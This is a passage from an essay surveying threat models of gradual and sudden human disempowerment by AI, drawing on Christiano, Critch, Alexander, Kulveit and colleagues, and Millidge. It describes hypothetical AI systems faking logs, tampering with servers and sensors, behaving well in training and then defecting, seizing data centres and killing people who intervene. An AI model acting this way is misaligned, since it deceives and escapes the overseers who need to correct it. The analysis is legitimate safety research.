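Readers also disagreed about how bad the permanent version of Part I would be. Clarke's later summary of the two parts first described people as unable to steer their future. A reader replied that this was too optimistic about a time when AI systems were taking apart the solar system, and Clarke added extinction as a possible ending of Part I and the most likely ending of Part II. He still expected Part I to be less severe on average, because its systems have goals loosely connected to what people want and might leave people alone. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's earlier essay, doubted that Part I would be less severe. He thought almost any easily measured goal would lead to something like Yudkowsky's microscopic smiling faces if a system pursued it hard enough, although this might take decades.

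### The perfect performance review

In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano described how the measurement problem of Part I could cause the takeover of Part II. He imagined AI systems as employees who care only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work. If it fakes its weekly figures, the manager can start judging it on what still looks good after a month. Each extension of the period fixes every problem seen so far.

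The remaining danger is that AI systems commit a larger and longer-lasting fraud than any before. If they do nearly all the work, including checking other AI systems, they could together take over the review process and give themselves perfect scores permanently. This could happen even if none of them started with any interest in power. In the 2023 talk, Christiano ordered the possible frauds by scale, from flattering a human judge to faking the logs, tampering with a server, and finally disempowering humanity. He didn't expect to see systems go through every stage, because a smaller fraud that people detect and punish is a mistake for the system.

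Christiano told Filan about another route, which he called far more speculative. A system might have some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and behave well in training so that developers would build more systems like it. If many systems did this, they might all defect together. He thought both routes led to much the same outcome.

Christiano's best guess was that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour essentially obsolete in one to five years. He expected that by then AI would also be running most of the important armies, unless people were very careful.

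Even so, Christiano expected a quiet failure by default, because he doubted that people would push back very hard. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but finds that nothing ever happens, and who can't tell whom to talk to or hold responsible. If people did push back and tried to switch the machines off, he thought the result could be manipulation or violent conflict.

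## Critch's production web and processes nobody controls, 2016–2024

The rich person in Christiano's comparison can't tell which subordinate to blame, but Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that in some cases nobody would be to blame. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several ways humanity could die out because of AI without any single person, company or machine being the cause. It credits parts of the idea to earlier writers, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander.

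### Alexander's essays

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He took the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a passage reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he explains that imagining a demon makes it easier to see that nobody is in charge, though nobody literally blames one.

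*Moloch*, a reference page on LessWrong, quotes the essay's account of how competition traps people. Some competitors find they can get more of what everyone is competing for by giving up something else they value. They prosper, and those who refuse drop out. Once everyone left has made the same sacrifice, nobody is further ahead than before, and all are worse off. Overfishing works this way, since a crew that catches less mostly leaves more fish for its rivals.

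Alexander applied similar reasoning to an automated economy in his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, raising its profits each time. Later an automated investment fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy could keep growing, and perhaps even reach other planets, without doing anybody any good.

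Alexander saw a difficulty with his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human customer. People also provided the original investment. He suggested two ways this might fail by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots might trade with one that turns mining robots into steel, and the pair could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted either product. Or each company in a long chain might serve the one before it slightly badly. If each of a hundred companies preserved 99 per cent of the purpose passed to it, only 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive to the end of the chain. At 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would survive. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that customers never complain.

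Alexander's automated economy is one of the best-known gradual stories, but in 2016 he did not expect it to happen. He still favored the sudden account, and thought a superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it. The automated economy was what he would expect if Hanson was right that no intelligence explosion was near.

### Structural risk

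Critch also drew on two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, when somebody misuses a system or the system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also ask how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and called the resulting dangers structural.

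Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and one prominent interpretation holds that this helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how important the railways were, but if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed.

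Investigators of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car found that its vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for an emergency stop. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

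Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person had acted differently. If not, they compare the event to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off. This question has no clear answer for the Uber crash. An engineer who refused to turn off the brake might have saved a life, but a colleague under the same pressure might have turned it off a month later.

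Structural risk has remained a somewhat unclear category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) describes one idea in this area as essentially the same as Critch's, and warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

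### A walk to a restaurant

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, for a process that keeps going whoever carries out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who choose the route, can change places with those behind them and the group will still arrive at the same restaurant. It might be easier to keep one member away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else than by diverting that person alone.

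Critch thinks a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) usually depends on a control loop, meaning feedback that keeps the process on course. In the economy, he thinks competition plays this role, because slow producers lose business to faster ones. He warns against treating a RAAP as an agent. He doesn't think every RAAP is harmful, and he endorses a proposal for a market in which regulators would compete to find ways to make AI safe.

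### The production web

Critch's main example takes place in an economy where AI improves over years. In the first version, it goes like this:

1. Companies buy software that studies their finances and communications and recommends business decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and some companies even replace their chief executives with it.
2. Companies that automate slowly fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
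3. Mostly automated companies in mining materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with robotic factories that can make almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. One of these companies develops software that does engineering and improves the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
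5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to understand what is going on. They also have no legal case, because antitrust law looks at consumer welfare and consumers are getting wonderful products very cheaply.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down.
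7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers, and one company later uses the engineering software to build the management software. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then grow rich by loosening their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries either copy them or lose importance. Officials find that they could stop the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, similar to the war Butler's Erewhonians had fought.

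Critch changes who does what in each story but keeps the ending, to persuade readers that competition produces the same outcome whichever jobs are automated first. If so, redesigning or shutting down one company's AI would not prevent it. The stories illustrate this claim more than they support it, because Critch wrote all three endings. He never varies his most important assumptions, that companies must automate to survive and that governments fail to act together. One commenter, who made every person they mentored in AI alignment study the post, still thought it assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what they do.

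### Flash wars and flash economies

Critch wrote other stories in which events move much faster. In his flash war, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. A system then malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, officers who read the false report retaliate because they have public orders to do so. Everyone dies in both versions. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would help, but he thinks the policy of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause.

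The second version is a useful warning that a human in the loop adds little safety if their orders are to believe the machine. But real officers have not always followed such orders. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Some processes are less agent-agnostic than they look, because the outcome depends heavily on who is on duty.

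The flash economy is a production web that forms within months. A company gives away software for automated bargaining, and programmers use it to build organisations that negotiate and carry out contracts without human managers. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They build free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts, so hardly anyone wants to regulate them. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and people die out as in the slower stories.

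Critch concludes from this that the same process can run at very different speeds, and that researchers should concentrate on the process. The comparison isn't quite fair, because he changed more than the speed. In the flash economy, the automated organisations publish selected news to keep public support, and armed drones visit heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Nothing in the slower stories comes as close to a deliberate seizure of power.

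### Growing at 3 per cent or 10 per cent

Competition could reduce human control without anyone choosing that result. In a hypothetical example, half of an economy consists of firms in which people review every important decision, and these firms grow by 3 per cent a year. The other half has dropped the reviews and grows by 10 per cent.

| Year | Output of firms with review | Output of firms without review | Share of output with review |
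|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 67 | 130 | 34% |
| 20 | 90 | 336 | 21% |
| 30 | 121 | 872 | 12% |

The firms with human review more than double their output, and their managers might feel they are doing well, but the firms still end up with about an eighth of the economy.

If a campaign at the start persuaded a fifth of the faster firms to bring back their reviewers, people would review 17 per cent of output after 30 years instead of 12. If instead a law reduced the advantage of dropping review, so that the faster firms grew by only 5 per cent a year, the share would be 36 per cent. Critch thinks that in cases like this it is better to change the conditions of competition than to work on one company at a time.

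The result depends on the faster firms keeping their seven-point advantage for three decades. They would do much worse if the missing reviewers had been preventing expensive mistakes. The illustration also leaves out whom the faster firms work for, which became the main dispute between Critch and Christiano.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano replied at length in the comments under Critch's post. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate completely and reinvest most of what they earned. But he argued that a company with intent-aligned AI could do this as well as any other, and its shareholders would own the proceeds. People already trade, compete and reinvest, and most of what they produce still serves somebody. He asked when an aligned company would start using its resources against its owners, and why its automated chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the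 board. If oxygen were running out, aligned machines would presumably work as hard to secure it as to build factories.

Critch answered that the board might choose to give up those conversations. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first checks regularly that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, which Critch called a failure of bargaining. Antitrust law may make such an agreement harder to reach.

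Christiano still thought the chief executive was plainly misaligned. In his view, standard examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they want, and one that does good things only when people can check, while knowing that its other actions will kill them.

Some of this disagreement was about words. Christiano tended to call a system either aligned or misaligned, while Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree and distrusted people who rounded "nearly aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is very far from 1. That is a good reason to worry if a million decisions must all go right, but people can usually survive a bad decision if someone notices and corrects it.

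Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company would lose by caring about people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that an investor who saved 95 per cent of their income when others saved an average of 99 per cent would lose only about half of their share of the world as the economy grew 10,000-fold. In the illustration above, the cautious firms lose three quarters of their share while the economy grows only tenfold. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost almost nothing in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a real advantage early on, when it would decide who won. He didn't estimate how large the advantage would be.

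To explain how the production web might arise, Critch described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a faction that cares mostly about efficient production grows too gradually to alarm the leaders. The other culture copies it to keep up. The two factions then cooperate better than the original cultures do, because it is easier to agree on production than on everything people value.

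Christiano couldn't see why the firms would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the firms that gave theirs away. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But a deal like that would also benefit their owners, so it doesn't explain why the owners would die.

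Carl Shulman, who had questioned Christiano about robot armies two years earlier, largely agreed with him this time. He argued that governments with honest AI advisers would learn that everyone in their countries, including their leaders, was about to die. He added that a handful of governments had enough power to force a slowdown and were few enough to strike a bargain. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, thought people could ask aligned AI to work out how AI systems should cooperate. Both arguments hold only if good advice arrives before leaders lose the ability to act on it.

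Another commenter suggested a flash war in which the AI on each side is mostly aligned but bad at military strategy. Its advice is sincere, and the leaders trust it because it has done well at other things. Shulman doubted that leaders would give irrevocable authority to systems that couldn't forecast such an obvious disaster. He also conceded that the United States and China might destroy the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. The flash war is harder for Christiano's side to answer than the production web, because it requires only overconfidence.

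Shah thought the production web would stop being plausible if people fixed either of the two failures, and Critch agreed. As written, the story does seem to require misaligned machines by the end, since a system that uses up its owners' air is hard to describe as trying to do what they want. Christiano's objection has less force against a milder outcome in which the owners of the insurance company at the beginning stay alive, rich and well served but cannot take back the decisions they handed over.

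### Christiano's own version

Christiano had written a similar story some months earlier, and Critch's post prompted him to publish it in April 2021 as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. It assumes that alignment is harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently than he expected.

AI builds factories and weapons so quickly that people can no longer follow the details and start judging the AI by its results. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and in a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city as long as the reports from the city look good. People respond with more cameras, better auditors and penalties for any fraud they discover later. This works for a time. People could still switch everything off and find out what the factories are doing, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

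Machines gradually take over building and checking the sensors as well. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always find something frightening to report, and eventually nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Finally, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with ones that will always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

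Christiano's story closely resembles the production web until the last few steps. But he insisted that every machine in it was misaligned. Each one looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, rather than trying to help people and failing because of what the other machines do. He would therefore prefer to change the individual machines' goals. As in his 2019 post, dependence on the machines grows gradually, but the final loss of control is abrupt and violent.

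Speed matters more to Christiano than it does to Critch. He set the story in a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point when AI transforms everything. He thought a faster change would be much more frightening and a slower one much less so, since people would have time to solve the problems.

### From a story to an estimate

The production web grew out of Critch's earlier work. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he and David Krueger separated the problem of one person instructing one AI system from the problem of many people delegating work to many systems. Critch later described one of the risks in that report as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction, both caused by automation.

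Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell returned to the subject in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. One of its categories is diffusion of responsibility, in which many people create or use the technology and nobody in particular is accountable for the harm. The production web belongs in this category, which is difficult for courts because they generally need a defendant.

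Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, offered an evolutionary explanation in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads more or less successfully because of them. AI systems could meet these conditions if developers build many kinds and base new ones on those that do well. Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armies would favour systems that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. His argument combines the two accounts, because a slow process produces the kind of machine that might attempt a takeover.

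Butler had also applied Darwin to machines, but in his letter machines spread by being useful to people. When people do the selecting, the traits they reward spread. Breeders made dogs gentler than wolves, and buyers who could detect deception might make AI more honest in the same way. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most convincing where buyers can't detect deception, or where machines do the buying.

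In his 2021 exchange with Shulman, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he estimated a 50 per cent chance of extinction through people gradually ceding control to AI, on top of the risk from more immediate dangers. Both estimates for gradual loss of control are personal judgements, and because the first was only a lower limit, we can't tell from them how much his view changed. He had gone to work on AI for healthcare partly because he thought an industry that looks after human bodies would have a lasting reason to keep people alive.

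## The gradual-disempowerment argument, 2024–2026

Critch and Christiano had made their cases largely through stories about particular companies and armies. From 2024, other writers tried to state the gradual account as a general argument, with premises readers could check one at a time.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh released the first version of her paper in January 2024 and later revised it for *Philosophical Studies*. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligence turning the world into paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

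Kasirzadeh aimed partly to connect researchers who studied existential risk with those who studied more familiar harms such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. The two groups tended to treat their subjects as separate. She argues that enough of these harms, acting on one another, could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. People still manage, more or less, until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too suspicious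 of one another to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response.

Small disruptions can weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units today, and that small disruptions lower this limit by 4 per cent a year. After 15 years the limit is 54, so a cyberattack of 60 units would destroy the society. If people had repaired half of each year's damage, the limit would be 74 and the society would survive the attack.

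Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore still depends on a sudden event at the end. It resembles Christiano's correlated automation failure, in which too many systems fail together during a crisis, but it doesn't require any system to seek influence. It is also not clearly about losing control to AI, because by the end neither people nor machines seem to be in charge.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why people could never rebuild. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because the world economy was growing again the following year.

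The phrase that later became standard appeared within weeks of her paper, in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The article describes companies that must adopt AI managers or lose to rivals that do, and political parties that face the same choice about using AI to win elections. Eisenpress compares the process to the careers of Hitler and Putin, who both gained power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it one by one. But the AI in this version still seeks power, in pursuit of an open-ended goal that somebody has given it, such as "increase sales".

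### Six claims

A paper published in January 2025 needed neither the trigger nor the power-seeking machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through ordinary competition, even if AI improves steadily and no AI system ever plots against anyone. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague, and one of his five co-authors, David Krueger, had written the 2020 report on existential safety with Critch. Their argument has six steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

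1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them serving people. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If they come to depend less on people, both influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
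4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so when one of them stops serving people, it can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events. In the worst case they could not even keep themselves alive.

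Kulveit and his co-authors use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI, meaning the degree to which a system gives people what they want. People maintain explicit alignment through voting, strikes and boycotts. Alignment is implicit when institutions serve people because they need people's labour and money. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee even if nobody involved in supplying it cares about the customer, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the café wants the money the customer earned elsewhere.

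Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment accounts for most of the good that institutions do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Having no such society for comparison also makes this the hardest of the six claims to test.

The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in most kinds of work, a claim the paper defends separately. Besides the competitive pressure that Critch had described, Kulveit and colleagues point to differences in cost. Developers can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety rules for their staff, but face few such costs for software. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. A student who thinks machines will soon do all translation has little reason to spend five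 years learning Finnish, and the resulting shortage of translators gives employers another reason to use AI.

Much of this is old, and Kulveit and colleagues cite a good deal of it, including Bostrom's whimpers, Alexander's automated economy and Critch's production web. Butler explained in 1872 why no manufacturer can afford to stop, and Kaczynski imagined an elite that no longer needed other people's labour. The 2025 paper adds a general explanation of why institutions have served ordinary people, and therefore of what people stand to lose when they are no longer useful. It also goes further than Christiano's slow story, in which the machines pursue poor substitutes for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose their influence even while every AI system does what its operator asks.

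Later writers have sometimes conflated the new argument with Kasirzadeh's. Chin defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But his example, in which machines take people's jobs until people can't afford to live, comes from Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy. That process needs no critical event, and people living through it might never be able to say which year things went wrong.

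The word "gradual" also causes some confusion. One reader of Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, thought that most people would take the word to mean many decades, and that at the current pace of AI progress the whole process might take a few years or even months. This is compatible with the paper, which explains how people could lose influence but sets no minimum time for it.

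### Richer and less important

About 60 per cent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The first figure measures income and the second measures spending, and they overlap heavily because most consumers live on their wages. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how much of the economy still consists of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, firms would no longer pass money to households through wages, and they would have less reason to make what households want.

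"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. In an invented example of the relative kind, output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 10 per cent, so labour's income still rises from 60 to 100.

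| | Before | After, with prices unchanged | After, with necessities ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Labour income | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Necessities that income could buy, at the old prices | 60 | 100 | 10 |

In the middle column, workers earn two thirds more than before. They would have some reason to feel things were going well, even though firms that once earned most of their money from people like them now earn it elsewhere. In the last column, the same pay buys a sixth of the food, housing and heating it used to.

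Necessities could become more expensive because AI companies would need some of the same land, energy and raw materials that people do. If a data centre can earn more from a field than a farmer can, the data centre's owner will outbid the farmer. Other goods might become very cheap at the same time, and Kulveit and colleagues give virtual entertainment and mood-altering drugs as examples. A person might then have plenty of entertainment but not enough food.

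They also warn that wages could mislead people about where the economy is heading. In a simple model adapted from economists' work, wages rise while AI is taking over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before the last tasks have been automated. A government that waited for pay to fall before acting would have lost most of its time to respond.

The table leaves out the other 900 units of output. If ordinary people own the machines or receive a large part of the profits through the state, they could afford the more expensive food. The case for absolute disempowerment therefore depends on who owns AI and who can tax it.

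### Governments that can do without their citizens

States have relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance partly explains the spread of public schooling and political rights, since a modern economy needs educated workers and a modern army needs motivated soldiers. The reliance also limits rulers. Even a totalitarian government must find people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems that replaced them might not refuse, and could also help the government predict protests and prevent them.

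The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or something similar. Citizens tend to take less part in politics when their government doesn't need to tax them, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. The same might happen in other countries if most of their tax revenue came from AI companies.

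Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy with a generous welfare state. It was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, which suggests that a country's existing institutions make a large difference. The blog No Set Gauge, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, describes the best case for a world where AI does the work as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone lives well in this future, but people without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Every oil state still needs people to run its ministries and protect its rulers, so the comparison with oil states may understate what would happen to a government that needed hardly anybody.

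One commenter on Kulveit's later essay asked why this hadn't happened already, since modern economies support many people who don't work, pay much tax or fight. Another answered that those who do take part care about relatives who don't. This is a serious difficulty for the second claim, because affection and moral belief keep pensioners fed whether or not they are useful. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that such feelings protect people only while those who have them hold some power, and that a worker who supports a pension for her father can still vote and strike. If so, usefulness matters less directly than the paper implies, and the important question is whether people can keep their political power after losing their economic role.

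### Culture without human hosts

The paper's argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and those that ruin their followers, such as a sect's ban on eating, tend to disappear along with them. This has limited how harmful ideas can be, though some harmful ones still spread. Once AI systems can also create, choose and pass on ideas, an idea could survive without benefiting its human followers.

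Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could make a model from a different company behave in much the same way.

The example is rather weak evidence for the larger claim. People spread the Sydney transcripts because they found them funny or alarming, so the pattern still depended on human interest. Companies also noticed the pattern and now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

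Relative disempowerment in culture might look attractive. The paper compares it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human art could likewise flourish while machines produced most new writing, music and conversation. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this isn't obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer away from harmful ideas.

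### Why one remedy can weaken another

If people lose their wages, a healthy state could correct the failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. The citizens would then depend on payments that the government could threaten to withhold, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

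The same thing can happen with other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains the power to decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the government to prevent abuse of that power also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate the voters.

These examples don't show that every remedy backfires. A government could give each citizen shares in AI companies instead of a monthly payment, which would leave people with income of their own. They would still need courts to enforce their ownership, as owners already do. The argument is strongest against plans that leave people relying entirely on a promise from the state.

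Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, criticizes how experts respond to the problem. One commenter explains the "shell game" as each specialist assuming that the solution lies in some part of society they know less about. An economist might expect the government to redistribute the profits, while a political scientist might expect economic growth to keep voters content. The "flinches" are moments when people approach the subject and then turn away. Kulveit thinks that careers and funding in AI safety have developed around other threats, and that fewer than ten economists were taking this one seriously at the time.

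Several commenters offered a simpler explanation. One had read only the summary and stopped there because the scenario seemed unlikely. Among other reasons, this commenter expected AI to improve faster and power to be more concentrated. Kulveit replied that he was describing how people engage with the argument, not cases where they ignore it. Another commenter wanted a detailed account of how a particular government or democracy might change over five years and thought the paper's short examples did not provide one.

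That complaint is fair, and people who take the problem seriously have made similar ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real chatbot conversations and measures a narrower "situational" disempowerment of individual users. It treats the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural.

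### Would honest advisers prevent it?

In the dispute over Critch's production web, Shulman had argued that governments with honest AI advisers would learn of the danger and act. A critic of the 2025 paper developed this objection in an online discussion with one of its authors. The critic assumed that developers can stop AI from telling outright lies, that nobody gives AI strong property rights, and that there is no world war. Under those conditions, the critic argued, the owners of companies would know what their machines were doing and could change them. If people were starving while machines built monuments, a politician could win an election by promising to stop it.

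The critic thought a few people might well end up with most of the power, but could not see how all of humanity would lose it. The critic argued that if AI-run companies still belong to shareholders, the shareholders should be able to spend the profits as they like. The critic asked for even a crude story in which every step was plausible and no human ended up with power.

The paper's author, speaking only for himself, agreed that developers could probably prevent outright lies, but he thought a lot of harm comes from relentless optimisation or from facts presented misleadingly. He also agreed that the law might never recognise AI rights, but expected AI to gain decision-making power in practice. A chief executive who learns that the company is doing harm can close a department, but this achieves very little if every competitor is doing the same harm to survive.

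Honest advice helps less than it seems to when people lose control in small steps. An adviser might truthfully tell a minister that automating the tax office will save £2 billion and slightly reduce the government's dependence on its staff. The minister accepts. She then hears similar advice about the courts, the border police and thirty other services, and each time the saving is large and the loss of human influence is small. The adviser could add up the losses and show her the total, as an intent-aligned one presumably would, but she might still go ahead because neighbouring countries are saving the money too.

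Good advice could even increase dependence. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which cites Kulveit and colleagues, describes a drift much like the one in Kaczynski's account. It continues until people would get worse results by deciding for themselves. At that point, an honest AI adviser would have to tell them to keep following its advice.

The critic's objection succeeds against the strongest form of the conclusion. Competition explains why nobody stops a profitable process, but why every government would let its own population starve is much harder to explain when honest machines could tell it how to prevent this. Relative disempowerment is easier to defend because it never produces an emergency that would make people act.

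The same author admitted that the paper has too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. He said he was interested in the subject in good part because he believed gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as an arms race does. So at least one of the six authors did not see the gradual account as a replacement for the sudden one.

### Would owning the machines protect people?

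An essay published before the paper partly answered the critic's question about shareholders. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) considers the hope that people could live off their investments while AI did the work, as aristocrats once lived off their land. He points out that the landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully. Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay for the example of the English aristocracy.

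Millidge gives five reasons why owners might lose their position:

- **New kinds of capital replace the old.** Land had been the main source of wealth, and then factories and railways earned far more.
- **Nobody can buy a share of everything.** Most growth comes from new companies, which outsiders find hard to invest in. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of the AI company xAI, which was open to the sultan of Oman but not directly to an American's retirement account.
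- **Some of the gains leak to other people.** A landlord who knows what a field will yield can take nearly all of it as rent. He has no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory owner keeps part of the profit. AI agents could build up savings in the same way.
- **Leaks add up.** Even a small loss in each round of growth eventually leaves the original owners with a small share of the total.
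- **Owners control less than they seem to.** Managers know the business and shareholders mostly don't, a gap that would widen if the managers were faster and cleverer than any human being.

A numerical example illustrates the fourth point. If each new generation of companies replaces the last, and people keep 90 per cent of their share of ownership each time, they will own about 35 per cent of the economy after ten generations. But if the economy doubled in every generation, they would be more than 350 times as rich as at the start. This is a fairly pure case of relative disempowerment. Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now throughout the transition, which he expects to last many decades or even centuries.

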